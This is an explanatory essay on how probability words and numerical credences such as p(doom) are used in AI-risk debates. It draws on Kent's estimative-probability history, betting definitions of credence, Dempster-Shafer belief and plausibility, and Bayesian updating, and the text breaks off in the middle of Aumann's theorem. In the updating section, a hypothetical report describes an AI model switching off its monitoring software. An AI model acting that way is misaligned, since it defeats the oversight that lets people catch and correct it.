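# Reconciling Probability Words and Numerical Credences in Debates About AI Futures

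## What probability words and probability numbers express

People express how likely an event is with probability words, such as "likely", "possible" or "cannot be ruled out", or with numbers, such as a 20% chance. Debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) mix the two. If one researcher calls human extinction through AI "a real possibility" and another puts the chance at 5% by 2100, a listener cannot tell from the sentences alone whether they disagree about the risk or are only wording it differently. This problem is much older than AI, and a well-known case comes from American intelligence work in the early Cold War.

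In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was on the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay written almost fourteen years later, he recalls that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days after publication what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who with his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other Board members, all of whom had agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

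Nobody had noticed the disagreement because nobody had needed to give a number. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, the Board had presided over a nearly final text, and a committee of agency heads had revised and approved it. At each stage people agreed on a sentence, but each could read his own odds into it. Kent and his colleague Max Foster were shaken most by the Board members' failure to communicate with each other, even more than by their failure to reach their readers. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether there had been any real agreement in five months of apparent agreement.

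### Credence, odds and conditional probability

Each Board member had a credence, the philosophers' term for a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%). Kent's credence in an attack was 0.65. Odds express the same belief as the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). Kent's odds were 65 to 35, or about 1.9 to 1 in favour. His least worried colleague put the odds of an attack at 1 to 4 and his most worried at 4 to 1, so the highest odds on the Board were sixteen times the lowest.

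A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The rule is P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.4 that someone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) this century, and a credence of 0.1 that someone will build it and it will wipe out humanity. Her credence in extinction given superintelligence is then 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If an interviewer asks her how dangerous superintelligence is, she could honestly answer either "10%" or "25%" based on the same beliefs.

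A credence needs some link to behaviour to be more than a figure of speech. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this link through betting. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's credence in an event is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and a person with incoherent credences can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose an analyst in March 1951 has a credence of 0.4 that an attack will come by the end of June, 0.4 that it will come between July and December, and only 0.6 that it will come by the end of the year. An opponent buys the bet on the whole period from him for 0.60 and sells him the two shorter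 bets for 0.40 each. The opponent keeps the 0.20 difference whether or not the attack comes, because any payout on one of the shorter bets cancels against the payout on the longer one. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against a person whose credences are coherent.

Coherence is a weak requirement. Two people can assign an attack probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 and both be coherent, and the theory so far gives no reason to prefer either assignment. Defining credence through betting also works poorly for events that would make money worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to define credence by the price a person considers fair for a bet, whether or not she would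 ever make it, and anyone who states a credence in human extinction is relying on this definition.

### What "there is a 10% chance" may report

Sometimes the speaker means a physical chance, a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The standard example is the probability that a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a principle that links chance to credence. If someone knows that an event has a 10% chance of happening, and has no further evidence about whether it will happen, their credence should also be 10%. Someone who has already seen a fair coin land heads does have further evidence, so their credence in heads should not stay at one half.

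A frequency is calculated from counts, so anybody with the same records can check it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of the merchant John Graunt, who in 1662 used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before their sixth birthday. The essay contrasts this with estimates of AI catastrophe, for which there are no such records. The contrast is fair, but requiring counts would also rule out many ordinary uses of probability. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* takes an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a surgeon gave the first heart-transplant patient a 70% chance of survival when there were no earlier operations to count. Even where counts exist, someone must choose which ones to use. The frequency of living to 80 is different for men, for non-smokers and for philosophy professors,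 so a man who belongs to all three groups has no single frequency.

The surgeon was stating a credence, and so are people who put numbers on AI catastrophe. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explanatory page on a term discussed below, says that a person who gives 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of some class of past cases. If one speaker says "10%" and another says "60%", they do not contradict each other in the way that two different measurements of a table would, since each number is true as a report of the speaker's mind. They disagree about the world only if a shared standard applies to both numbers. Philosophers disagree about how strict that standard is, with views ranging from requiring only coherence and a rule for updating on new evidence to holding that a given body of evidence permits exactly one credence.

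Credence is how likely someone thinks something is, while confidence, as used here, is how well evidence supports that judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and found it fair has a credence of 50% in heads, and so does someone who has never seen the coin and has no reason to favour either side. Ten heads in a row should barely change the first person's credence but might well change the second's. Speakers often conflate credence and confidence. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that the AI researcher Neel Nanda declined to tell an interviewer his probability of catastrophe because he was "not particularly confident in my answer". He evidently had an answer but withheld it because of how well supported he thought it was, so a listener could not tell from his refusal whether his concern was low or high.

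The word "possible" can easily shift between these meanings. Kent wanted analysts to reserve it for events that were neither certain nor impossible and for which the evidence supported no odds. Used that way, it describes the evidence and leaves the likelihood open. He conceded that in everyday speech people also use it for a low probability, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent. Writers also add "serious" or "distinct" to try to make it mean a high probability. Readers of the Yugoslav estimate could have understood the word in any of these ways, which may partly explain why the Board's numbers ranged from 20 to 80. Kent's remedy was a short table that matched five phrases to ranges of odds, an early version of the official word scales that several institutions now use.

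### Words that advise and alarm

A speaker can also use a probability word to tell the listener what to do. The 1951 sentence stated that an attack *should be considered* a serious possibility, rather than that it was one, and this wording is close to an instruction to prepare. Kent valued this use of probability words, and hoped that a bare "possible", used sparingly, would alert readers to the need for contingency plans. He also saw that a word's tone could mislead readers about the odds. On his table a 30% chance was "improbable" or "unlikely", but a 30% chance of something grave is highly significant, and a writer who called it improbable would probably sound much more dismissive than he meant to. Another writer with the same 30% in mind could choose "serious possibility" and cause alarm. The two writers would have the same credence but want the reader to attend to different things.

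The agencies reassessed the threat to Yugoslavia about six weeks after the first estimate. In the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), they listed twelve developments, including jet aircraft newly observed in most of the satellite states and Bulgarian divisions positioned along the Yugoslav border. They did not think these developments warranted the conclusion that an attack would come, but thought they gave "added emphasis" to the phrase "serious possibility", which they repeated, again without odds. A reader who had taken the phrase to mean 20% in March could not tell whether to raise that to 25% or 60%, or whether the analysts had kept the same odds and only wanted him to worry more.

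### What two speakers must fix: the case of p(doom)

Replacing words with numbers removes one source of confusion but leaves others. The clearest example in the AI debate is p(doom), an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to the Cosmos Institute, the term began as an inside joke among "rationalists", an online community with a strong interest in probability and AI risk. The programmer Tim Tyler used it in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, that community's main forum, which may have been its first appearance. It reached a wide public in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. One LessWrong user, in a post about Eliezer Yudkowsky, was surprised that he had asked people to stop using the term. The user had assumed that Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI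 extinction for two decades, more or less invented it.

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the probabilities that people have in mind when they state a p(doom): that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that everyone dies shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence. Each has its own crux, a question whose answer would change a disputant's credence in the main claim. The crux for one version is whether today's language models can lead to AGI at all, and for another it is how hard it would be to make a superintelligence safe. King describes his essay as speculation drawn from many arguments on Twitter, so it shows that people could easily talk past each other but not how often they do.

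Two people's probabilities are comparable only if they refer to the same event. In a comment on King's essay, a reader imagines Alice, who says her p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, who says his is about 5%. Alice means that humanity will probably lose control of its future to AI, and she is not especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob takes "doom" to mean killing everyone, which he too thinks unlikely. He puts loss of control at 95% and accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Their stated numbers are 85 points apart, but their probabilities for loss of control are within a few points of each other. Their real disagreement is about whether that outcome is tolerable, and it never comes up. A comment on *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, gives another reading of the number, as the probability that catastrophe is already inevitable, though speakers usually mean only the probability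 that it will happen.

A credence also depends on the period it covers. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is a steady 0.2% a year. Their credence in catastrophe is then about 2% over ten years and about 18% over a hundred. If one person gives the ten-year figure and an opponent gives the hundred-year figure, they may have identical views.

The third thing to specify is what people will do about the danger. Yudkowsky's first objection to p(doom) is that a useful figure would be conditional on action. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* similarly complains that the bare number makes catastrophe look like a constant of physics, when effective regulation might greatly reduce the risk. Two people who agree on the risk from building superintelligence soon with present techniques may still give very different overall probabilities if only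 one of them expects governments to step in.

Matching numbers don't prove agreement either. Yudkowsky also objects that people with the same p(doom) can have very different models of how events will go, and that people treat the figure socially as a kind of astrological sign. King likewise calls it a shibboleth, a password that group members use to recognise each other. People can thus use a number to signal alarm or allegiance, much as they used "serious possibility".

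*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the term as a quick way to find out where someone stands. Its author, whose own figure is about 80%, would explain the basic arguments to an AI developer who answered "less than 1%", and would discuss what to do next with one who answered "80%". This seems right as a way to open a conversation. But Alice and Bob's figures differed by 85 points because they used different definitions, so even when the gap is very large, people need to ask what exactly each number is the probability of before drawing conclusions. The LessWrong post on Yudkowsky shares many of the objections but still prefers a rough numerical range to "probably" or "very unlikely" because, as Kent also complained, people do not all mean the same thing by those words.

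Definitions can get two disputants to consider the same event, by the same date, under the same assumptions about human action. Three further questions depend on evidence. The first is whether a reader takes a phrase to mean anything near the 65% its writer had in mind. The second is whether studying the same evidence brings people's credences together, or whether reasonable people can look at the same troop movements and remain at 20% and 80%. The third is whether past forecasts can show whom to believe if they do remain apart. No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951, which favoured the Board member who had given odds of 20 to 80. It didn't prove wrong the member who had put the chance at 80%, since an event with that chance fails to happen one time in five. It would take a longer record to show which man was the better forecaster.

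## Can one number express a belief about an event without precedent?

When Kent and his colleagues judged the threat to Yugoslavia, they could compare it with earlier invasions. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so nobody estimating the risk from AI can make a similar comparison. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think all such estimates therefore lack a sound basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they identify three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a number, and conclude that none works for extinction through AI.

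### Narayanan and Kapoor's three routes

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Such a set of past cases is called a reference class. For car accidents, the choice of class might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for twenty years, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation or a state's withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction through AI far closer to unique than Tetlock's examples. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these helps predict whether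 anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

A forecaster without past cases might still be able to derive a probability from a theory. In one story Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel inside one of them. Scientists come close to this with asteroids. From thousands of observed small impacts, they can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy and extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find these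 assumptions much shakier than those about asteroids, and the calculation doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which they regard as a guess. They argue that calling it a "subjective probability" only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, some participants' estimates were at least a hundred times higher than others'. A good record on other questions would not show whom to believe, they argue, because scoring cannot detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

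Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends such estimates, that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events. They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but not to forecasting it as an academic exercise or to companies using the results. A ban on the open release of AI models would burden many people who reject the premises behind it, and in their view a liberal state must give those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They argue that a forecaster's hunch, even a good one, is not such a justification. They do see a role in policy for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because these events are less rare and a forecaster can develop a relevant record.

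They have kept to this position since. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they repeat that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack a foundation, and add that the costs and benefits of most policies are also very uncertain. They advise governments to choose policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), warns policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they turn from probabilities to the burden of proof, and argue that restrictions need a stronger justification when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm. Their newsletter's index, *At a glance*, still lists the 2024 essay among the foundational ones. Neither author dismisses the danger. In a 2026 interview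 with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about", though he expects AI's large effects to take decades.

### The case for giving a number anyway

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) describes an imaginary team of experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and report that it is very unlikely. Most people would accept this as sensible, although the team has built no formal model. But "very unlikely" also describes a landing on Pluto by 2050, and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would need new physics. The experts could invent more phrases to separate these cases, or they could say "5%". A space agency might act differently at 5% than at 25%, and "unlikely" covers both. Alexander thinks anyone who allows the phrase should allow the number,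 since the same reasoning produces both and the number is clearer.

Critics often complain that giving a number implies more knowledge than the speaker has. Alexander replies that a probability describes only the relative likelihood of outcomes, so he gives heads a 50% chance both on a fair coin and on one he suspects is biased in an unknown direction. Ordinary words work the same way. He answers "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, based on dozens of studies, and also when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, though nobody has ever suggested it as a cause. Listeners can ask how much evidence supports an answer.

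He also claims that a person with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. He argues that if this sounds absurd, it is because people know a lot. They know that most technologies do not destroy the world and that the world has lasted a very long time, but also that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is. Weighing such facts leads to a number, possibly a very low one. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks the 50% claim, which does seem to be the weakest part of his case. A person who knew nothing could equally divide the future into three outcomes, in which AI destroys the world, improves it or leaves it much as it was, and give each a third. But the rest of his argument does not depend on this claim, since nobody knows that little.

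Alexander's best evidence is the record of teams such as Samotsvety, which has won forecasting contests. Suppose the team gives a president's impeachment a 17% chance. An oil trader who relies on the team's figures will do better in the long run than one who relies on random numbers. Alexander thinks such a figure should be called a probability, and invites anyone with a philosophical objection to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. But a trader can check Samotsvety's figures over many questions. Alexander himself gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to that number because nobody can check whether it is useful in the same way.

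Forecasters also say that numbers make changes of opinion easier to follow. On 28 January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", a phrase much like the one that caused Kent trouble. The combined forecast on the website Metaculus that day was 45%, up from 34% in mid-December. It reached 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Readers could see from these figures how much more worried forecasters had become. Regular estimates of AI risk could similarly show how far opinion moves after a serious accident or a new law, even if nobody can say which estimate is right. Numbers also make people easier to hold to account, because a commentator who gives probabilities for next year's AI developments and is repeatedly wrong cannot later claim to have meant something else.

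According to the most modest defence of p(doom), the figure carries only about one bit of useful information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. It separates people who put the risk somewhere between 10% and 90% from people who are very confident one way or the other. Two people within the middle range would gain little from arguing over 30% and 70%. But if one person answers "above 90%" and another "below 0.1%", and they mean the same thing by doom, their disagreement about regulation becomes much easier to understand.

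### What refusing a number leaves undecided

People can refuse to give a number and still rely on a judgement of likelihood. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks that predictions about AI catastrophe vary so much "because we are clueless". But she also thinks that superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, are probably closer to the truth than another group. The superforecasters' estimates were a few percent or less, while the other group's was about 30%. She could not judge which was closer if she were completely clueless about the likelihood of catastrophe.

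Narayanan and Kapoor make similar judgements. They suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, they commented that this was about a thousand times too high for that label. That would put their limit for techno-optimism at about 0.015%. This limit need not be their own credence, but it is hard to see how they could set it without some view of what a reasonable credence is.

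The policy advice in *AI as Normal Technology* is a better test of whether refusing to give a number avoids judging how likely catastrophe is. The paper lists many measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems and protections for whistleblowers, and a government can adopt these without making that judgement. But it also cautiously recommends that governments promote open models, though it notes that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Suppose for illustration that promoting open models brings a gain of 1 unit if superintelligence never becomes a danger and a loss of 99 units if it does. The expected gain then outweighs the expected loss only if the chance of danger is below 1%. A government that adopts the policy for its expected benefits is acting as though the chance is below 1%, even if no official has stated a figure.

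The two authors reject this way of deciding. They would give weight to the principle that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs, which a person can hold without estimating anything. This is consistent, but the principle only determines who has to justify themselves, not how likely the harm is, and the authors do take a position on that likelihood. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay pointed out that they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. If uncertainty weakens the case for restrictions, it also weakens this prediction.

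They also use reference classes themselves. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that their outlook depends on treating AI as continuous with past technologies. They can defend this up to a point, since there are many examples of slow adoption, including electricity, while human extinction has no precedent. But their critics deny that AI belongs in the same class as these technologies, and the history of electricity cannot show that it does.

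Some opponents of credences want to do without them entirely. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends thinking of possible courses of action, exposing them to criticism, and choosing the one that survives best, with effort roughly proportional to the decision's importance. Much sensible policymaking probably works like this. But the importance of a decision about AI depends partly on how likely the danger is, so policymakers still need to judge that likelihood to decide how much effort to spend.

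### Belief and Plausibility

Another response to scarce evidence is to use more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

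Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star on the next roll to degree 1/6. Two sides are definitely blank and three are unseen, so up to four sides could have a star, and a star is possible to degree 4/6. If the observer wants to know how likely a star is, she might assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones she has seen. One in three of the seen sides has a star, so she would answer 1/3. All three answers are reasonable, and they come from the same evidence.

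Lohn takes his terms from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics also called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief, which differs from credence, is the strength of the evidence for a claim, here 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against the claim, here 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The gap between the two, 3/6, measures ignorance. In ordinary probability, a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so a probability of 1/6 for a star would mean 5/6 for a blank. Beliefs can add up to less than 1. Here they are 1/6 for a star and 2/6 for a blank, and the remaining 3/6 supports neither.

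An expert can describe the risk from AI in the same way, with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn calculates a probability from the first two as C/(C + N). An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and another with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore both have a probability of 0.25. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks either outcome is still possible, with one chance in four of catastrophe. Her Plausibility is also 0.25. The second has almost no evidence in either direction, and his Plausibility is 0.997. If both simply say "25%", a policymaker cannot tell that further research might completely change the second expert's mind but would be of little use to the first.

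Lohn uses the same idea to reinterpret a study in which sceptics put the risk of extinction through AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.0005, the sceptics with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn infers from the participants' arguments that the groups did differ in Belief.

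The conversion to a probability is less reliable than these examples suggest. Lohn's formula leaves out the amount of ignorance, and it gives strange results when all the evidence is on one side. In one of his examples, an expert with the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] is 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, and the formula turns this into a probability of 100%. Another natural rule is to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, much as Alexander gives 50% where he knows nothing. That rule would give the same expert a probability of 60%.

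| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability as C/(C + N) | Probability with ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

With an even split, the two experts who both said "25%" no longer have the same probability.

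A policymaker who avoids the conversion must still decide how to act on two numbers. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 100. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 10%. For the expert with almost no evidence, Belief is far below 10% and Plausibility is far above it. If the policymaker acts on Plausibility, she will buy the safeguard, but by the same rule she must pay for protection against every danger that nobody has studied. If she acts on Belief, she will ignore each danger until strong evidence arrives, which may be too late to prevent extinction. She could take a weighted average of the two, but she would have to choose the weights herself and would again be acting on a single number.

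### Combining sources that conflict

Policymakers usually hear from several experts, so they need a rule for combining the experts' Belief and Plausibility values. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, the probability that neither has good evidence is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Their combined Belief in catastrophe is therefore 0.32, higher than either expert's alone.

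The result is different if each expert assigns the remaining weight to no catastrophe. The experts then agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is contradiction. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest, giving a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 but Plausibility rises to 0.32. The same two figures, 15% and 20%, can produce a combined Belief of 32% or about 4%, depending on whether the experts meant the remainder as ignorance or as belief that no catastrophe will occur.

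The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous example of how Dempster's rule can go wrong. One doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and assigns 1% to a brain tumour. A second doctor is 99% certain of concussion and also assigns 1% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else as contradiction and scales this weight up to 1, which makes the tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves the tumour at 0.0001 and counts the rest as ignorance, which is safer but gives the hospital almost no information.

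Part of the trouble lies in the inputs, because each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. The absurd result depends on treating both doctors as infallible. Lohn sometimes discounts experts' judgments for limited reliability and assigns the discounted part to ignorance. If the hospital treats each doctor as 90% reliable in this way, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour about 1%. Even at 99% reliability, the tumour gets only about 1.5%.

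Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will be catastrophic, another is 99% certain that it will be safe, and neither admits any ignorance. Dempster's rule combines their views into a Belief of 50% with no ignorance, the same as for a fair coin, so the policymaker can't tell that the experts contradict each other. Both rules also assume independent evidence, but many people who estimate AI risk have read the same arguments. For such cases, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which gives something close to an average.

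Lohn concedes that the variety of rules and their sometimes paradoxical results are an important shortcoming. He also notes that analysts have had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief. But his main recommendation requires no arithmetic. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and then to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

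### Credence intervals

A range is a simpler way to express scarce evidence. Someone might have a credence in extinction of "between 1% and 20%", meaning that the evidence does not favour any number in that range over the others. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this possibility in a footnote. Forecasters use proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for stating her true credence. The rules assume that this credence is a single value, but people's beliefs about AI tend to cover a wide range. A forecaster who has to give one number then does best to report the mean. If she finds 0.1%, 1% and 20% equally reasonable, the mean is about 7%, although two of her three figures are 1% or lower.

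A reader who sees only a single precise probability can't tell how much it depends on the method used to reach it. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a risk of 42.22% from the author's model and a final estimate of 17.42% that takes everything into account. The author had earlier adjusted the model's result with a method that reduced the risk more than tenfold, and now considers that method completely wrong.

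The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational credences must nevertheless be sharp, meaning that each is a single number. He imagines a person who is about to be offered two bets on the same claim, one right after the other. The first bet loses her $10 if the claim is true and wins her $15 if it is false. The second wins her $15 if the claim is true and loses her $10 if it is false. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. With any sharp credence, she should take at least one of them, because the first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%. But if her credence is the whole interval from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the interval and bad at the other. Many accounts of interval credences therefore allow her to refuse both bets and give up a certain $5. Elga concludes that nobody has a satisfactory rule for acting on such credences.

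Defenders of intervals reply that she should consider the two bets together, since she knows both are coming. Refusing both is worse than accepting both whether the claim is true or false, so a rational plan would rule it out. But once she has refused the first bet, the second offers the same gains and losses it would have offered on its own, so it seems odd that the earlier refusal should oblige her to accept. People do hold themselves to plans, so the reply has some force, but it means that an interval can guide action only with a further rule. Belief and Plausibility have the same weakness. An interval is easier to explain than they are, though it does not separate evidence for a claim from evidence against it.

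### Reporting likelihood and confidence separately

Elga's argument is about how to act, so someone could accept it and still want to tell listeners more than a single number. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser propose that analysts report likelihood and confidence separately. An analyst would give a probability for the event, then describe how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much new information might change the estimate.

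These details can matter as much to a decision as the probability does. A government with an estimate of 30% may do well to wait if it expects decisive information next month, but it gains nothing by waiting if there is nothing more to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend the proposal, think forecasts of AI extinction do poorly on two of the three points, because they have no sound basis in evidence and reasonable opinions vary widely. They also doubt that forecasters will get much evidence that could change their minds, which would be a reason not to wait for it.

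Reporting a probability separately from the evidence behind it keeps what is useful in Alexander's view that the number need not describe that evidence. Alexander leaves it to listeners to ask about the evidence, whereas Friedman and Zeckhauser would have the speaker volunteer it. Neel Nanda withheld his probability of catastrophe because he had little confidence in it, but he could have given the number along with that warning. He would have needed to word the warning carefully, since "low confidence" is vague and a listener could easily take it to mean that catastrophe is unlikely.

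Reporting the strength of the evidence and the extent of disagreement alongside a probability would not turn a guess into a justification for restricting anyone's freedom. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to explain how they reached their numbers and on what evidence, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough for the purpose. An official who reads "5%, on weak evidence, with wide disagreement among informed people" could reasonably fund more research and still refuse to ban anything.

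## Updating on shared evidence and shared causal models

Suppose Maya and Tom have agreed on what counts as an AI catastrophe and on the date by which it would have to happen. Maya gives it a 20% chance and Tom gives it 1%. They then read the same report, in which testers at an AI company describe catching a model switching off the software that monitored it. How far each should change their estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if a claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

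### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a credence when new evidence comes in. With odds, it takes one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Maya and Tom both think there was a 60% chance of a report like this if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Maya's odds go from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises her credence from 20% to about 43%. Tom's odds go from 1/99 to 3/99, which raises his credence from 1% to about 3%. They gave the report the same weight, but the gap between their credences grew from 19 percentage points to 40.

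Maya's odds were about 25 times Tom's before the report and still are, since both tripled. Further reports of the same strength leave that ratio unchanged, while the gap between their probabilities, in percentage points, first widens and then narrows.

| Reports accepted | Maya | Tom | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 1 | 43% | 3% | 40 |
| 2 | 69% | 8% | 61 |
| 3 | 87% | 21% | 66 |
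| 4 | 95% | 45% | 50 |
| 7 | 99.8% | 96% | 4 |

Someone who met them after the third report might well think that the evidence had polarised them, although they had agreed about every item.

The repeated multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one report does not make another more likely. If the second report is a newspaper's account of the first, it adds almost nothing. People can also disagree about which reports are independent, so if Maya counts four incidents where Tom counts one incident and three retellings, she will reach 95% while he reaches only 3%.

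Tom might also reject the ratio of 3 because he thinks testers design their tests to provoke such behaviour and would find it just as often in harmless models. His ratio would then be 1, and he would stay at 1% however many reports he read. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI extinction largely reflect the beliefs people held when they took up the subject, which would be expected if most of the available ratios were close to 1. Maya can dispute a ratio of 1 for a particular report. She and Tom would do better to argue about the 60% and the 20% than about their totals.

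### Aumann's agreement theorem

So far Maya and Tom have had the same evidence. When people have different evidence, each person's credence is informative because it reflects what she has seen. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who revise their credences by Bayes' rule must have equal credences, and so cannot "agree to disagree", if two assumptions hold. First, they must have a common prior, meaning the same credences before either of them learned anything private. *Game Theory* (2015), a textbook, describes people with a common prior as like-minded. Second, their present credences must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

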